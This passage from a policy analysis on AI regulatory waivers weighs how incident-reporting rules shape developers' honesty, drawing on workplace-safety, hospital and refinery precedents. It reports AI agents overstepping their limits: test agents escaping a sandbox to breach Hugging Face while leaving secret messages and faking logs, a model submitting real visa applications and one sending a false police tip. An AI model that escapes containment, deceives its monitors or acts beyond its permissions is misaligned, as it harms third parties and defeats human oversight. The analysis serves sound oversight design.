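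Factories gained little by reporting a low rate. OSHA made about 7,500 of these inspections among 78,000 high-hazard factories in fiscal year 1987, so a factory had roughly a one-in-ten chance each year of an inspection, which a low rate might shorten. If that incentive led factories to leave out enough cases to lower reported rates by even 5 percent, an AI developer whose whole product depends on a waiver could underreport by much more. But this is a guess, because a regulator would probably watch a handful of waiver holders more closely than OSHA could watch 78,000 factories.

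### Inspections aimed at the highest injury rates

In 1999 OSHA began sending inspectors to the individual workplaces with the highest injury rates, using figures it had been collecting directly from employers for a few years. An employer still gained by reporting fewer injuries. Yet the best studies of this programme find that inspections reduced injuries and that underreporting is unlikely to explain the result.

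OSHA set a cutoff for each round of inspections. Li and Singleton (*The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, 2017) compared workplaces just above the cutoff with workplaces just below it. The two groups should have been similar, except that those above the cutoff were much more likely to be inspected. They found that an inspection lowered the rate of injuries leading to days off, restricted duties or a job transfer by about 20 percent in the following calendar year. The total injury rate did not fall by a statistically significant amount, and the effect did not appear in later years.

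Li and Singleton give four reasons for doubting that inspected employers had merely learned to report less. Employers sent in their rates before OSHA set the cutoff, which made it harder to aim just below it. Employers did not cluster just below the cutoff. Inspectors audited past records, which should discourage employers from falsifying new ones. And when OSHA inspected workplaces again within a year of the inspection round, it cited few for record-keeping violations: 0.32 percent of those above the cutoff and 0.35 percent of those below.

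These are good reasons to think that inspected employers did not underreport injuries more than others did, as the estimate assumes, but they are weaker evidence that employers in general reported everything. An employer who does not know the cutoff still has a reason to omit injuries, and if many did so, reported rates would fall generally without forming a cluster. Citations may also be few partly because ordinary inspections find little. In fiscal year 1987, inspectors cited record-keeping violations in 8 percent of all inspections, but at 75 percent of the factories whose logs they rebuilt.

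Li and Singleton suggest that the odd pattern in the results arose because injuries became less severe, so some cases that would have led to restricted duties needed only medical treatment. Employers would have produced the same pattern by relabelling injuries that were just as severe as before.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, have stronger evidence because OSHA had assigned some of the inspections at random. They found 9 percent fewer serious injuries at inspected workplaces over the next five years. They note that an inspection could reduce reporting, if an employer hides injuries to avoid another visit, or increase it, if an employer fined for a careless log starts keeping a complete one. To limit this problem, they focused on injuries that caused missed workdays, which employers are less likely to misreport, and ran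 a check that excluded every workplace OSHA had ever cited for record-keeping. They also cite a Minnesota comparison of employers' figures with compensation claims, which found no systematic underreporting.

The later studies do not overturn Ruser and Smith, because they mostly measure how inspections affect workplaces, while Ruser and Smith studied what employers do when a low figure can keep the inspector away. The later programme also gave employers less to gain by underreporting. In the 1980s the cutoff was the manufacturing average, so a factory near it could win the exemption by leaving an injury or two off its records. In Li and Singleton's sample, only about 14 percent of workplaces were above the main cutoff. OSHA also audited a random sample of employers' records, and it put some employers that reported very low rates, or did not respond at all, on the inspection list to test their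 figures.

A regulator that has to use counts could copy those features, but the moving cutoff would be hard to reproduce. A sandbox may have only a dozen participants, and each will soon work out how many incidents the regulator tolerates.

### Pressure on the people who fill in the log

Workers and doctors can keep an employer's injury count low without the employer falsifying anything. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009) surveyed a representative sample of doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who treat injured workers. Two-thirds had seen workers who feared punishment for reporting an injury. More than half had felt pressure from company officials to play down an injury or illness, and nearly half had felt it from workers. More than a third said officials or workers had asked them for treatment that was inadequate for the injury but would keep it out of the employer's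 injury log. One practitioner described a manager who took an injured worker from clinic to clinic until somebody certified that first aid was enough.

Many employers gave prizes or bonuses to workers at sites with few recorded injuries. Seventy-two percent of the practitioners thought these schemes encouraged people to work safely, but more than three-quarters thought workers sometimes hid injuries because of them. If one worker reported a bad back, the whole crew could lose its prize. Among practitioners who had felt pressure from workers, 61 percent knew of such a scheme at a site whose workers they treated, compared with 41 percent of those who had felt none. That gap does not prove that the prizes caused the pressure, and the survey measured what practitioners saw, not how many injuries went unreported.

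If an AI company's waiver depended on a low incident count, the company would have a reason to pay its staff for low counts too. Even if the waiver only required reports, the company might, out of habit, tie the prescription manager's bonus to quarters with no reported incidents. The agreement should forbid such bonuses. It could let the company pay staff for finding faults and repairing them quickly, though a bonus for each fault found would lead staff to pad their reports.

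### An exemption that depends on a low injury rate

OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs are more like an AI waiver, because the relief lasts for years. Since 1982 OSHA has admitted workplaces with strong safety systems and exempted them from routine inspections, although it still inspects after a death, a serious injury or a complaint. GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) counted 2,174 member sites in 2008, more than twice as many as in 2003. To join, a site needs an injury rate below its industry's average. It then reports its rates to OSHA every year. If its three-year average rises above the industry's, OSHA must either put it on a plan to lower the rate or give it conditional status for a year.

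The rates that sites reported were not reliable. GAO found discrepancies between the figures sites submitted and those OSHA staff found on visits. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2014) checked a hand-picked sample and found that 60 percent of the reported rates differed from the source documents by more than half. These findings show that OSHA was extending exemptions based on numbers it had not checked well enough. They do not prove that sites were hiding injuries, because a wrong rate can be too high as well as too low, and a hand-picked sample cannot give the error rate for the whole programme.

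OSHA did not apply the condition consistently either. The inspector general found that 13 percent of participants had stayed in the programme despite above-average injury rates or citations for safety violations, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA’s VPP controls are insufficient*. GAO looked at the 30 member sites where workers had died between January 2003 and August 2008. The programme's files did not record what its staff had done about any of the deaths. Some of the sites had committed violations connected with the deaths, and some remained members although they no longer met the programme's standard.

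This leniency might have encouraged candid reporting if sites could have counted on it. But under the written rules, sites still risked consequences if their rates rose. They therefore had a reason to keep their reported rates low, while workers got little of the protection that the threat of consequences was meant to provide.

### Hospitals that classify their own infections

In October 2008 Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, stopped paying hospitals extra to treat certain conditions that patients had acquired in their care, including infections from catheters, so a hospital could lose money for each case. The hospital still receives the extra payment if the patient already had the condition on arrival, and the hospital itself records whether that was so.

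*Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals* (Lee et al., 2012) used infection figures that 398 hospitals and hospital systems had collected for public-health monitoring, not for billing. It found that nonpayment had no measurable effect on two kinds of catheter infection. *Effect of Medicare's Nonpayment for Hospital-Acquired Conditions* (Waters et al., 2015) used a different set of hospitals and found that the same two infections declined faster after nonpayment began, though falls and pressure ulcers did not.

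One explanation for the weak results is that hospitals rarely lost money. Meddings and colleagues (2012) examined Michigan hospital bills in *Effect of Nonpayment for Hospital-Acquired, Catheter-Associated Urinary Tract Infection*. In 2009 the rule reduced payment for such an infection in 25 of about 780,000 stays, because the bills hardly ever identified an infection as caused by a catheter in hospital.

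In *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs*, Bastani, Goh and Bayati (2019) looked for mislabelled infections by comparing states with stricter and looser rules on reporting medical harm. They estimated that about 10,000 of the 60,000 infections that Medicare paid for each year as "present on admission" had begun in hospital. Some of these would have been honest mistakes, since it is often unclear when an infection started.

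AI incidents leave at least as much room for judgement. In the prescription case, the hospital blamed an old allergy, and the company could agree without telling an outright lie. If the company loses its waiver at the sixth incident, its staff will find such explanations more persuasive.

### A low count before a disaster

Suppose that a developer did report every incident honestly. A low count could still mislead the regulator about the failures that matter most.

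On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack that opened to the air, and the vapour caught fire and exploded. Fifteen people died and 180 were injured. The refinery had a low rate of personal injuries at the time. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) that relying on this rate had not given a true picture of how well the refinery controlled its dangerous processes. The same vent system had released flammable material in eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004.

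Injury rates mostly count falls, cuts and strains, because those are what usually hurts people at work. A refinery can lower its rate with handrails and gloves and still have faulty instruments on a tower. The prescription service's incident count could miss a serious danger in the same way. The service might harm only two patients in two years, both through rare combinations of drugs, and then install an update that misreads the dosage field for every customer overnight. The earlier count would not have warned the regulator, but a report that the previous update had briefly misread the field in testing might have.

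### Wording the condition

The condition should therefore ask for something that a developer can always deliver, however badly its system performs. A clause on renewal could read:

> The agency shall renew this waiver if the developer has filed every required report completely and on time, has monitored the system as this agreement requires, and has made the repairs agreed after each report. The agency shall not refuse, shorten or narrow a renewal because of the number of incidents the developer reported, and shall not rank developers by that number. The agency may restrict or suspend the system if the developer has not controlled a hazard that is likely to cause serious harm, regardless of how the agency learned of the hazard. Time under suspension does not count towards the term of the waiver.

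The requirement to report "completely" needs a limit, or a developer could lose its waiver over an incident that nobody could have found. The reference to monitoring limits the requirement to incidents the developer knew about and those the agreed monitoring would have shown.

The developer should also have to file when nothing has happened. Otherwise, the regulator cannot tell a quarter without incidents from one in which the developer forgot to report. OSHA's experience suggests that agencies have to enforce this requirement too. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2021) estimated that employers had submitted the required yearly injury summary for only 46 percent of the workplaces that owed one for 2018. OSHA identified nearly 220,000 employers that might not have filed, mailed reminders to about 27,000 of them, and cited 255 over nearly two years. Since OSHA used the summaries to choose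 which workplaces to inspect, an employer with a bad record could be better off not filing than reporting accurately. An AI regulator with only a dozen waivers to supervise should be able to catch every late report.

Officials who have read forty incident reports may find it hard to ignore the number, even if the clause requires them to. The agency can help by having them decide renewals from a short checklist on whether the reports were complete and the repairs were done, and by requiring written reasons for any refusal.

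The clause still lets the agency act when a system injures one patient after another, as regulators must and legislators would want. If three reports describe the same fault and the company has not made the repair it promised, the agency can refuse renewal on that ground. If the company tries to fix the fault but fails, the agency can suspend the system, or the part of it that handles the dangerous drug.

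Under this clause, honest reporting can still cost the developer money through suspension, but much less than losing the waiver would. Suppose a two-year waiver is worth $100 million and each serious report carries a one-in-five chance of a three-month suspension. Even if the lost months were never given back, each serious report would cost the developer $2.5 million on average, compared with $20 million if it carried the same chance of losing the whole waiver. Adding the suspended time to the end of the term reduces the cost further, though customers may leave during the suspension.

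In a few cases, a system should lose its exemption even if its developer has reported incidents candidly. When a fault keeps hurting patients and nobody can repair it, protecting them matters more than getting further reports. The agreement should define these cases in advance by how severe the harm is and whether repairs have failed. If it says only that "too many" incidents will end the waiver, developers have to guess how many they can safely report. Even with clear criteria, some developers may report less after seeing an honest company lose its waiver.

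## Define which events must be reported, including near misses

The renewal clause protects a developer that has filed "every required report", so the agreement also has to define which events require a report. If the definition is vague, a developer can leave out most of its failures without lying.

Suppose the prescription company must report "serious" harm to patients. A patient takes a double dose for a week, feels dizzy, misses two days of work and recovers. The company's lawyer advises that this wasn't serious, so the company doesn't have to report it, although the opposite advice would have been just as reasonable.

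Vague wording also lowers the expected cost of not reporting. If somebody discovers the event later, the developer can argue that it didn't have to report it, and it loses the waiver only if the regulator disagrees. If r is the chance that the regulator would count the event as reportable, staying silent costs pr(F + V) on average instead of p(F + V). In the earlier example with q = 0.05, reporting costs $8 million, and hiding an incident that clearly counts costs $20.2 million. If r is only 0.3, silence costs about $6.1 million, so the developer doesn't report. Reporting costs less than silence only if r is above about 0.4, and the threshold is usually higher because few regulators would punish a mistaken reading as harshly as deliberate concealment, as this calculation assumes.

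*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on what an AI incident is as of July 2025, so agencies have no settled definition to adopt. The paper's working definition includes near misses, which the American state laws mostly leave out.

### The Hugging Face breach and the state laws

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, but it had not told them to attack a real company. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to a legal complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They gained access to five customer datasets and injured nobody. Hugging Face disclosed the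 breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its agents were responsible.

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident". The three laws define the term identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Only California's was in force at the time, because the other two take effect at the start of 2027. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), an event counts if it fits at least one of four descriptions:

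- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

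A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The Hugging Face breach caused no harm on that scale, so only the description of a deceptive model could apply.

In July, Arnold and Llerena examined each element of that description and found each one doubtful. At the time, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, outside investigators from the research nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published a report on the breach. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make it much easier to argue that the agents engaged in deception.

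The exception for evaluations is a weaker obstacle than some coverage suggested, because it covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking inside a closed environment. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the law as expressly excluding that kind of test, but Arnold and Llerena's view that the exception arguably doesn't apply fits the text better.

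The hardest element to satisfy is the increase in catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider a breach with limited financial harm and no injuries far from a disaster that kills dozens of people. But the breach arguably did increase catastrophic risk, because the statute's definition specifically includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and this breach involved both. A developer could weigh both arguments honestly and still conclude that it had nothing to report.

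California officials reached that conclusion. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Snow testified more than two weeks before the investigators published their evidence about the logs. The law gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report, but whether this event counted depended partly on facts that outsiders couldn't establish until late August. Arnold and Llerena argue that a report is supposed to produce that kind of information, so a law shouldn't require a developer to have it before reporting.

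California's legislature could have avoided much of this. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, late amendments narrowed the descriptions of stolen weights and lost control to cases involving death or bodily injury. Before that change, the breach would have had a good chance of counting as a loss of control. Now, if a thief copied the weights of one of the world's most capable models, the developer would have no duty under SB 53 to tell the state unless someone was injured or killed as a result.

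On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach under consumer-protection and public-nuisance law. He alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Even if both figures are right, they don't show how many incidents OpenAI should have reported, because no American law clearly covered them. A state has to define which incidents must be reported before it can measure underreporting.

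A month after the breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

### What the federal and European definitions would cover

In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary guidance on AI incidents with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* defines a *control incident* as an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these compromise the policies, controls or security measures that limit its task or keep it under human oversight. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A *control near miss* is an event that did not become a control incident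 but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one.

The Hugging Face breach and the visa applications that prompted the task force's October warning both fit this definition, which doesn't require proof of deception, injury or a risk of catastrophe. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic's model was supposed to fill out a practice visa form. When the form failed to load, the model found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications. The department processed none of them, and the episode probably would not have counted under the state laws.

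A waiver that copied the federal definition would miss important failures. The definition leaves out actions that an adversary directs, so it wouldn't cover a case where a fraudster tricked the prescription system into renewing opioids. It also leaves out ordinary mistakes made within the system's permissions, such as renewing the wrong drug, even when they put a patient in hospital. The reporting condition therefore needs a test based on harm as well as one based on control.

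It also needs firmer wording. Terms like "significant" actions, "implicit" policies and "reasonably foreseeable" risks are harmless in voluntary guidance, because nobody loses anything by reading them narrowly, but each one lowers r in a condition worth $100 million to the developer. Severity scores might eventually give these terms a fixed meaning, but the agencies have left them to future work.

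Europe's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office. The definition covers death or serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) explains that this definition arguably would not cover the Hugging Face breach either. European Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

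Although unsure whether it had to, OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. California's officials considered the same event unreportable. The Commission's guidance, which explicitly mentions breaches, may have encouraged OpenAI to report. But the victim had already made the breach public, so OpenAI had little to lose by reporting it. The case is therefore weak evidence of how developers would treat an event that only they know about.

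### Why safety engineers collect near misses

In 2005, a tower at BP's Texas City refinery overflowed, leading to an explosion. The Chemical Safety Board found that liquid had risen too high in the same tower during most start-ups over the previous five years. BP did not investigate those start-ups as near misses.

Near misses happen more often than accidents and can expose the same problems, such as a faulty gauge or a missing check, before anyone is hurt. They also show which safeguard worked. If a pharmacist catches a wrong drug at the counter, the company learns that its software failed and that only the pharmacist's attention kept the drug from reaching the patient.

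After Texas City, the Board recommended that the industry develop better measures of danger than injury rates. The American Petroleum Institute responded with *Process Safety Performance Indicators for the Refining and Petrochemical Industries* (2010), which sorts events into four tiers. Tier 1 covers the most serious leaks and other releases, and Tier 2 covers smaller ones. Tier 3 covers challenges to safety systems, such as a pressure-relief valve that had to open. Tier 4 covers the routines that keep a plant safe, including whether inspections happened on time. The top two tiers are meant for public reporting and the lower two mainly for use within each plant.

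AI regulators could copy how the standard separates its tiers. A release can qualify for Tier 1 if more than a set quantity of a given substance escapes within an hour, even if no one is hurt. Engineers may still disagree about how much escaped, but the threshold leaves little room for personal judgments of seriousness. An AI agreement could use similar criteria, such as whether an agent reached a computer outside its test environment, or whether a prescription left the system with a different dose from the one in the patient's record.

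A plant's own staff need a broader definition. In *Near-Miss Incident Management in the Chemical Process Industry*, Phimister, Oktem, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2003) drew on more than 100 interviews at 20 chemical and pharmaceutical sites. They divided the handling of a near miss into seven stages, from noticing it to checking that the repair was done. An event that nobody recognises as a near miss never reaches the later stages, so they favoured a definition broad enough to include unsafe conditions as well as events. This suits a programme inside a company, where an unnecessary report wastes an hour of an engineer's time. But a company that could lose its waiver by guessing wrong needs to know exactly which events it must report.

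The American offshore oil industry combines voluntary and mandatory reporting. Since 2015, companies and their workers have been able to report near misses to SafeOCS, a confidential system that a federal statistical agency runs for the offshore safety regulator. In 2016, the regulator made it compulsory to report failures of well-control equipment, such as the large valves that seal a well during a blowout. A valve failure may hurt nobody, but a company has much less room to dispute whether a valve failed than whether an event came close to disaster. The mandatory part therefore covers failures of named safeguards, while reporting near misses that are harder to define can stay voluntary.

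### Whether near misses predict accidents

Some safety managers use near misses to estimate how many accidents are coming. The idea dates from Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance official who wrote in 1931 that among 330 similar accidents, 300 would cause no injury, 29 a minor injury and one a major injury. In 1969 Frank Bird, who also worked for an insurer, analysed about 1.75 million accidents reported by 297 companies. For every serious injury, he found 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses. The near-miss figure came from interviews with workers, because companies had not recorded most of those events.

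If such a ratio were fixed, an AI regulator could predict serious incidents from near misses and suspect any developer that reported a serious incident without the expected number of near misses. But Fred Manuele, a safety engineer, argued in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) that nobody can check the original ratio, because Heinrich's files no longer exist. He also rejected the common inference that reducing minor accidents will reduce serious ones in proportion.

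Heinrich's defenders can still make the more modest claim that near misses and accidents have the same causes. Wright and van der Schaaf (2004), in *Accident versus Near Miss Causation*, complained that earlier studies had confused this claim with the claim about ratios. They compared the causes of near misses, damage and injuries on British railways, and only 3 of 21 types of cause appeared in significantly different proportions. The result supports using near misses to find out what is going wrong on a railway, but it doesn't support any particular ratio, and it can't show that AI systems behave the same way.

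An AI regulator should therefore use near-miss reports to learn about causes, not to calculate a developer's risk from the number of reports. The ratio of near misses to accidents is even less likely to be stable in AI than in industry, since a developer can change its whole system overnight. Developers could also easily meet a required ratio by reporting trivial events.

### Mandatory or voluntary near-miss reports for AI

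*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends making near-miss reports mandatory and covering incidents during training, testing and internal use. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, but the public learned of that year's breakouts only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, victims and government evaluators.

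Whether reporting covers internal use matters for a waiver. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require reports only after deployment, which would have missed the Hugging Face breach. If the prescription company's waiver requires reports only on the version patients use, the company would not have to report that next month's version misread the dosage field in testing.

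The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, prefers voluntary channels for near misses. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that broad reporting triggers would produce so many reports that officials would miss the important ones, and that vague triggers would lead each company to report different things. The Forum also expects companies to share less with one another if sharing can trigger a duty to report to the government.

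These companies have an interest in the answer because they would have to file the reports, but the inequality partly supports their position. A near miss usually leaves no victim, so p is very low. Suppose a near miss has a 2% chance of coming to light and costs $100,000 to write up. If the waiver is worth $100 million and the penalty is $1 million, hiding the near miss costs about $2 million on average. Reporting it is cheaper only if the report has less than about a 1.9% chance of ending the waiver. A mandatory rule that left developers worried about their waivers would probably produce few reports, all of harmless events. GovAI recommends a trial of safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports, which would address part of this problem.

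The record of voluntary sharing is hard to judge. The Forum reports that the first year of sharing among its members led to concrete safety improvements, but it gives no figures. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the details of how companies implement and use the agreement are unclear. In any case, the agreement so far covers sharing among companies, and an agency that has lifted a rule for one of them needs to receive near-miss reports itself.

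Other proposals base the duty to report on an event's severity. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) calls for combining mandatory and voluntary reports. A proposal described in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* would require reports of events such as deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure, and keep reports of near misses voluntary.

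For a waiver, though, the offshore model seems better than a blanket mandate or a purely voluntary channel. The agreement can list the safeguards that justified waiving the rule, such as the allergy check, the dose limit and the barrier around test agents. The company would have to report whenever one of them failed, even if no harm followed, and could report other near misses voluntarily. The Forum's concern about volume applies less here, because a sandbox has few participants and each would report these failures in a batch. Arnold and Llerena also accept a broad trigger where the report is short, and would reserve narrow triggers for more burdensome disclosures.

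### When the deadline starts

The laws and codes already in use differ as much over when a deadline starts as over its length. The EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which explains how developers can comply with the AI Act, sets different deadlines for different kinds of serious incident. American securities rules add another model, as Merken and Scarcella (2026) describe in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*

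| Rule | Time allowed | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| SANDBOX Act (not enacted as of February 2026) | 72 hours | The incident occurs |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | The developer discovers the incident, or the imminent risk |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The developer learns that its model was involved |
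| US securities rules for public companies | Four business days | The company determines that a cybersecurity incident is material to investors |

New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours, according to Fischer and Presta.

If the reporting clock starts at the event, a company can't postpone the deadline by failing to look for problems. But, like the clock in the Cruz bill, this penalises companies that find a problem late and report it at once. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected the tip in late September and notified the police in early October. A 72-hour deadline running from the event would have passed weeks before Anthropic detected the tip.

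The securities rule has the opposite weakness, because the reporting deadline runs from the company's own decision. The rule forbids unreasonable delay in deciding, but a company can spend weeks on an investigation and call the delay reasonable. OpenAI similarly waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of the country's Medicare system, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

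Discovery is the best of these starting points, provided the agreement defines it. An automated monitor may flag an event on Monday, an engineer may read the alert on Thursday, and a lawyer may agree the following week that it was an incident. Counting every alert as discovery would start hundreds of reporting periods for false alarms, but waiting for the lawyer's opinion would let the company choose when the period starts. The agreement could start the period when any employee first has information suggesting that the event may qualify, or seven days after a monitor flags the event, whichever comes first. The seven-day limit would stop a company from delaying the period by leaving alerts unread, but the agreement's monitoring requirement would have to stop it from running too few monitors.

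The company should also report when the event happened, when the first alert came and when it discovered the event. A regulator could then see whether a late report came from poor monitoring or from a decision to wait, and respond differently to each.

The Forum warns that deadlines set as if a company had already found the cause will produce premature and unreliable reports. A company can avoid this by filing a short notice first and a full account later, as Arnold and Llerena suggest for cases where a detailed early report would interfere with containing the damage. The European code similarly calls for an initial report, updates at least every four weeks while the problem continues, and a final report within 60 days after it is resolved. The code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death, presumably because a prompt warning can still limit an attack in progress.

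### Four events, sorted

A definition for the prescription waiver might read:

> The developer shall notify the agency within 72 hours of discovering that its system (a) may have contributed to a death or an injury that needed medical treatment, (b) took an action outside its permitted limits that reached people, computers or accounts outside the developer's control, or (c) has a fault likely to cause either result before the next quarterly report. Each quarterly report shall list every other failure of a safeguard named in this agreement, including failures in testing. Behaviour that a test was designed to produce, and that stayed within the test, is not reportable. If in doubt, the developer shall report the event. Reporting an event does not concede that it was reportable.

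The rule for doubtful cases raises r, because a developer that knew a case was doubtful and didn't report it could no longer defend itself by showing that the event fell outside the definition. The medical treatment threshold resembles one that employers evaded by choosing compliant clinics, but software companies rarely choose their customers' doctors, so this would be harder for them.

The company must urgently report that the wrong drug put a patient in hospital for two nights. The hospital blamed an old allergy, but judging from the engineer's logs, the software may have contributed, which is enough to require a report under this wording. The company can wait until its full account to explain the cause.

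Suppose next that an agent testing the company's software gets into a pharmacy chain's computers, reads a directory and leaves. Nobody loses money or data. This also calls for an urgent report, because the agent went beyond its limits and reached somebody else's system. Only the pharmacy chain can check what else the agent touched, and it can't check until someone tells it about the intrusion.

If the system renews a drug that the patient is allergic to and a pharmacist catches the mistake before it causes harm, the company can normally include the failed allergy check in its quarterly report. But if engineers trace the error to an update that every customer installed that morning, the company must report it within 72 hours, because other patients are likely to receive the wrong drug before the quarter ends.

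In the remaining event, the company builds a closed test to find out whether its model will deceive a monitor, and the model does. The company need not report this, because the test has worked and a duty to report every such result would give the company a reason to run fewer tests. If the model also alters the company's real logs, however, it has affected systems outside the test. The company would then have to include the event in its quarterly report, or report it within 72 hours if the fault could soon hurt patients or reach someone else's computers.

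## Decide what a report may be used for

Under the definition drafted for the prescription waiver, the company has to report an event if in doubt. Its lawyer will ask what others may do with the report. The agency might use it to fine the company, a state attorney general might ask for a copy, and the patient who spent two nights in hospital might rely on it in a lawsuit. Each possibility adds to c, the cost of reporting, and the agency that granted the waiver controls only some of them.

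### Three kinds of protection

"Safe harbour" can refer to at least three promises. An agency may promise not to use a report as evidence against the company that filed it. It may promise not to penalise the reported conduct, even if somebody else reveals it. Or it may promise a smaller penalty.

An example with invented figures shows how much these promises differ in value. Suppose the wrong renewal also broke a record-keeping rule that the waiver doesn't name. The fine is $5 million, and the agency has a one-in-five chance of discovering the violation on its own, so silence costs the company $1 million on average.

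| What the agency promises a company that reports | Expected fine after reporting |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $5 million |
| Not to use the report as evidence | $1 million, if the report gives investigators no leads |
| To cut the fine by 75 percent | $1.25 million |
| Not to penalise the conduct | None |

If this fine were the only consideration, a company without protection would do better to stay silent. If the agency can't use the report, the company's expected fine is the same whether or not it reports. With a 75 percent cut, a company that reports would pay $1.25 million for certain to avoid an average loss of $1 million. Reporting would be cheaper only if the cut exceeded 80 percent. A company that could lose a valuable waiver for concealing an incident has another reason to report, so a waiver can work with weaker protection than a purely voluntary scheme needs.

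A promise not to use the report is also hard to keep. An investigator who has read that the allergy check failed on a certain afternoon knows which logs to request and can then build a case without citing the report. The promise therefore has to cover evidence the agency found only because of the report, and the agency should have to show that the evidence it uses came from another source.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* points out that learning from failures and holding companies responsible for them often call for opposite designs. Systems that do both are rare, and a government may need a separate system for each. An agency that grants a waiver can't separate the two completely, because it has to use the same reports to decide whether the product is safe enough to stay on the market. But it can promise not to fine the company for what it learns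 from them.

### Liabilities that an agency cannot waive

An agency can waive its own fines and promise not to suspend a licence it issued, but it usually can't waive claims held by other authorities or injured people.

The SANDBOX Act would bar federal agencies by statute from enforcing the rules named in a waiver. Without such a statute, an agency can bind only itself and any other agencies that sign the agreement. A federal agency also can't drop a state's case, such as California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, which rests on state consumer-protection and nuisance law. Nor can a waiver from Utah or Texas excuse a company from federal law.

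A legislature would have to address private lawsuits. Both the Cruz bill and the European sandboxes leave people free to sue for damage. The White House task force's November 2026 recommendations concerned regulatory liability, so they wouldn't obviously stop customers from suing either.

The developer may not know how much a promise about lawsuits is worth. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that courts have few precedents for deciding whether the company that built a model or the one that deployed it should pay when an AI agent causes harm. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks nonetheless argue that existing liability law would work better than new AI rules. A government that relies on lawsuits to keep developers careful would undercut that policy by offering them immunity from lawsuits in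 exchange for reports.

People fear prosecution even where regulators are lenient. *EATM Safety Data Reporting* (2022) describes concern among European air traffic professionals that countries had made too little use of "just culture", the practice of not punishing honest mistakes while still punishing recklessness and concealment. Their main concern was that the courts made people afraid to report incidents for which they were partly or wholly responsible. Hudson's *Drawing the Line* likewise lists fear of prosecution for self-reported negligence as a reason people in aviation stay silent. A regulator can decline to send prosecutors a file, but they may open a case without one. The waiver should list the liabilities it doesn't remove, so that a company knows about them before it reports.

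### How American aviation protects people who report

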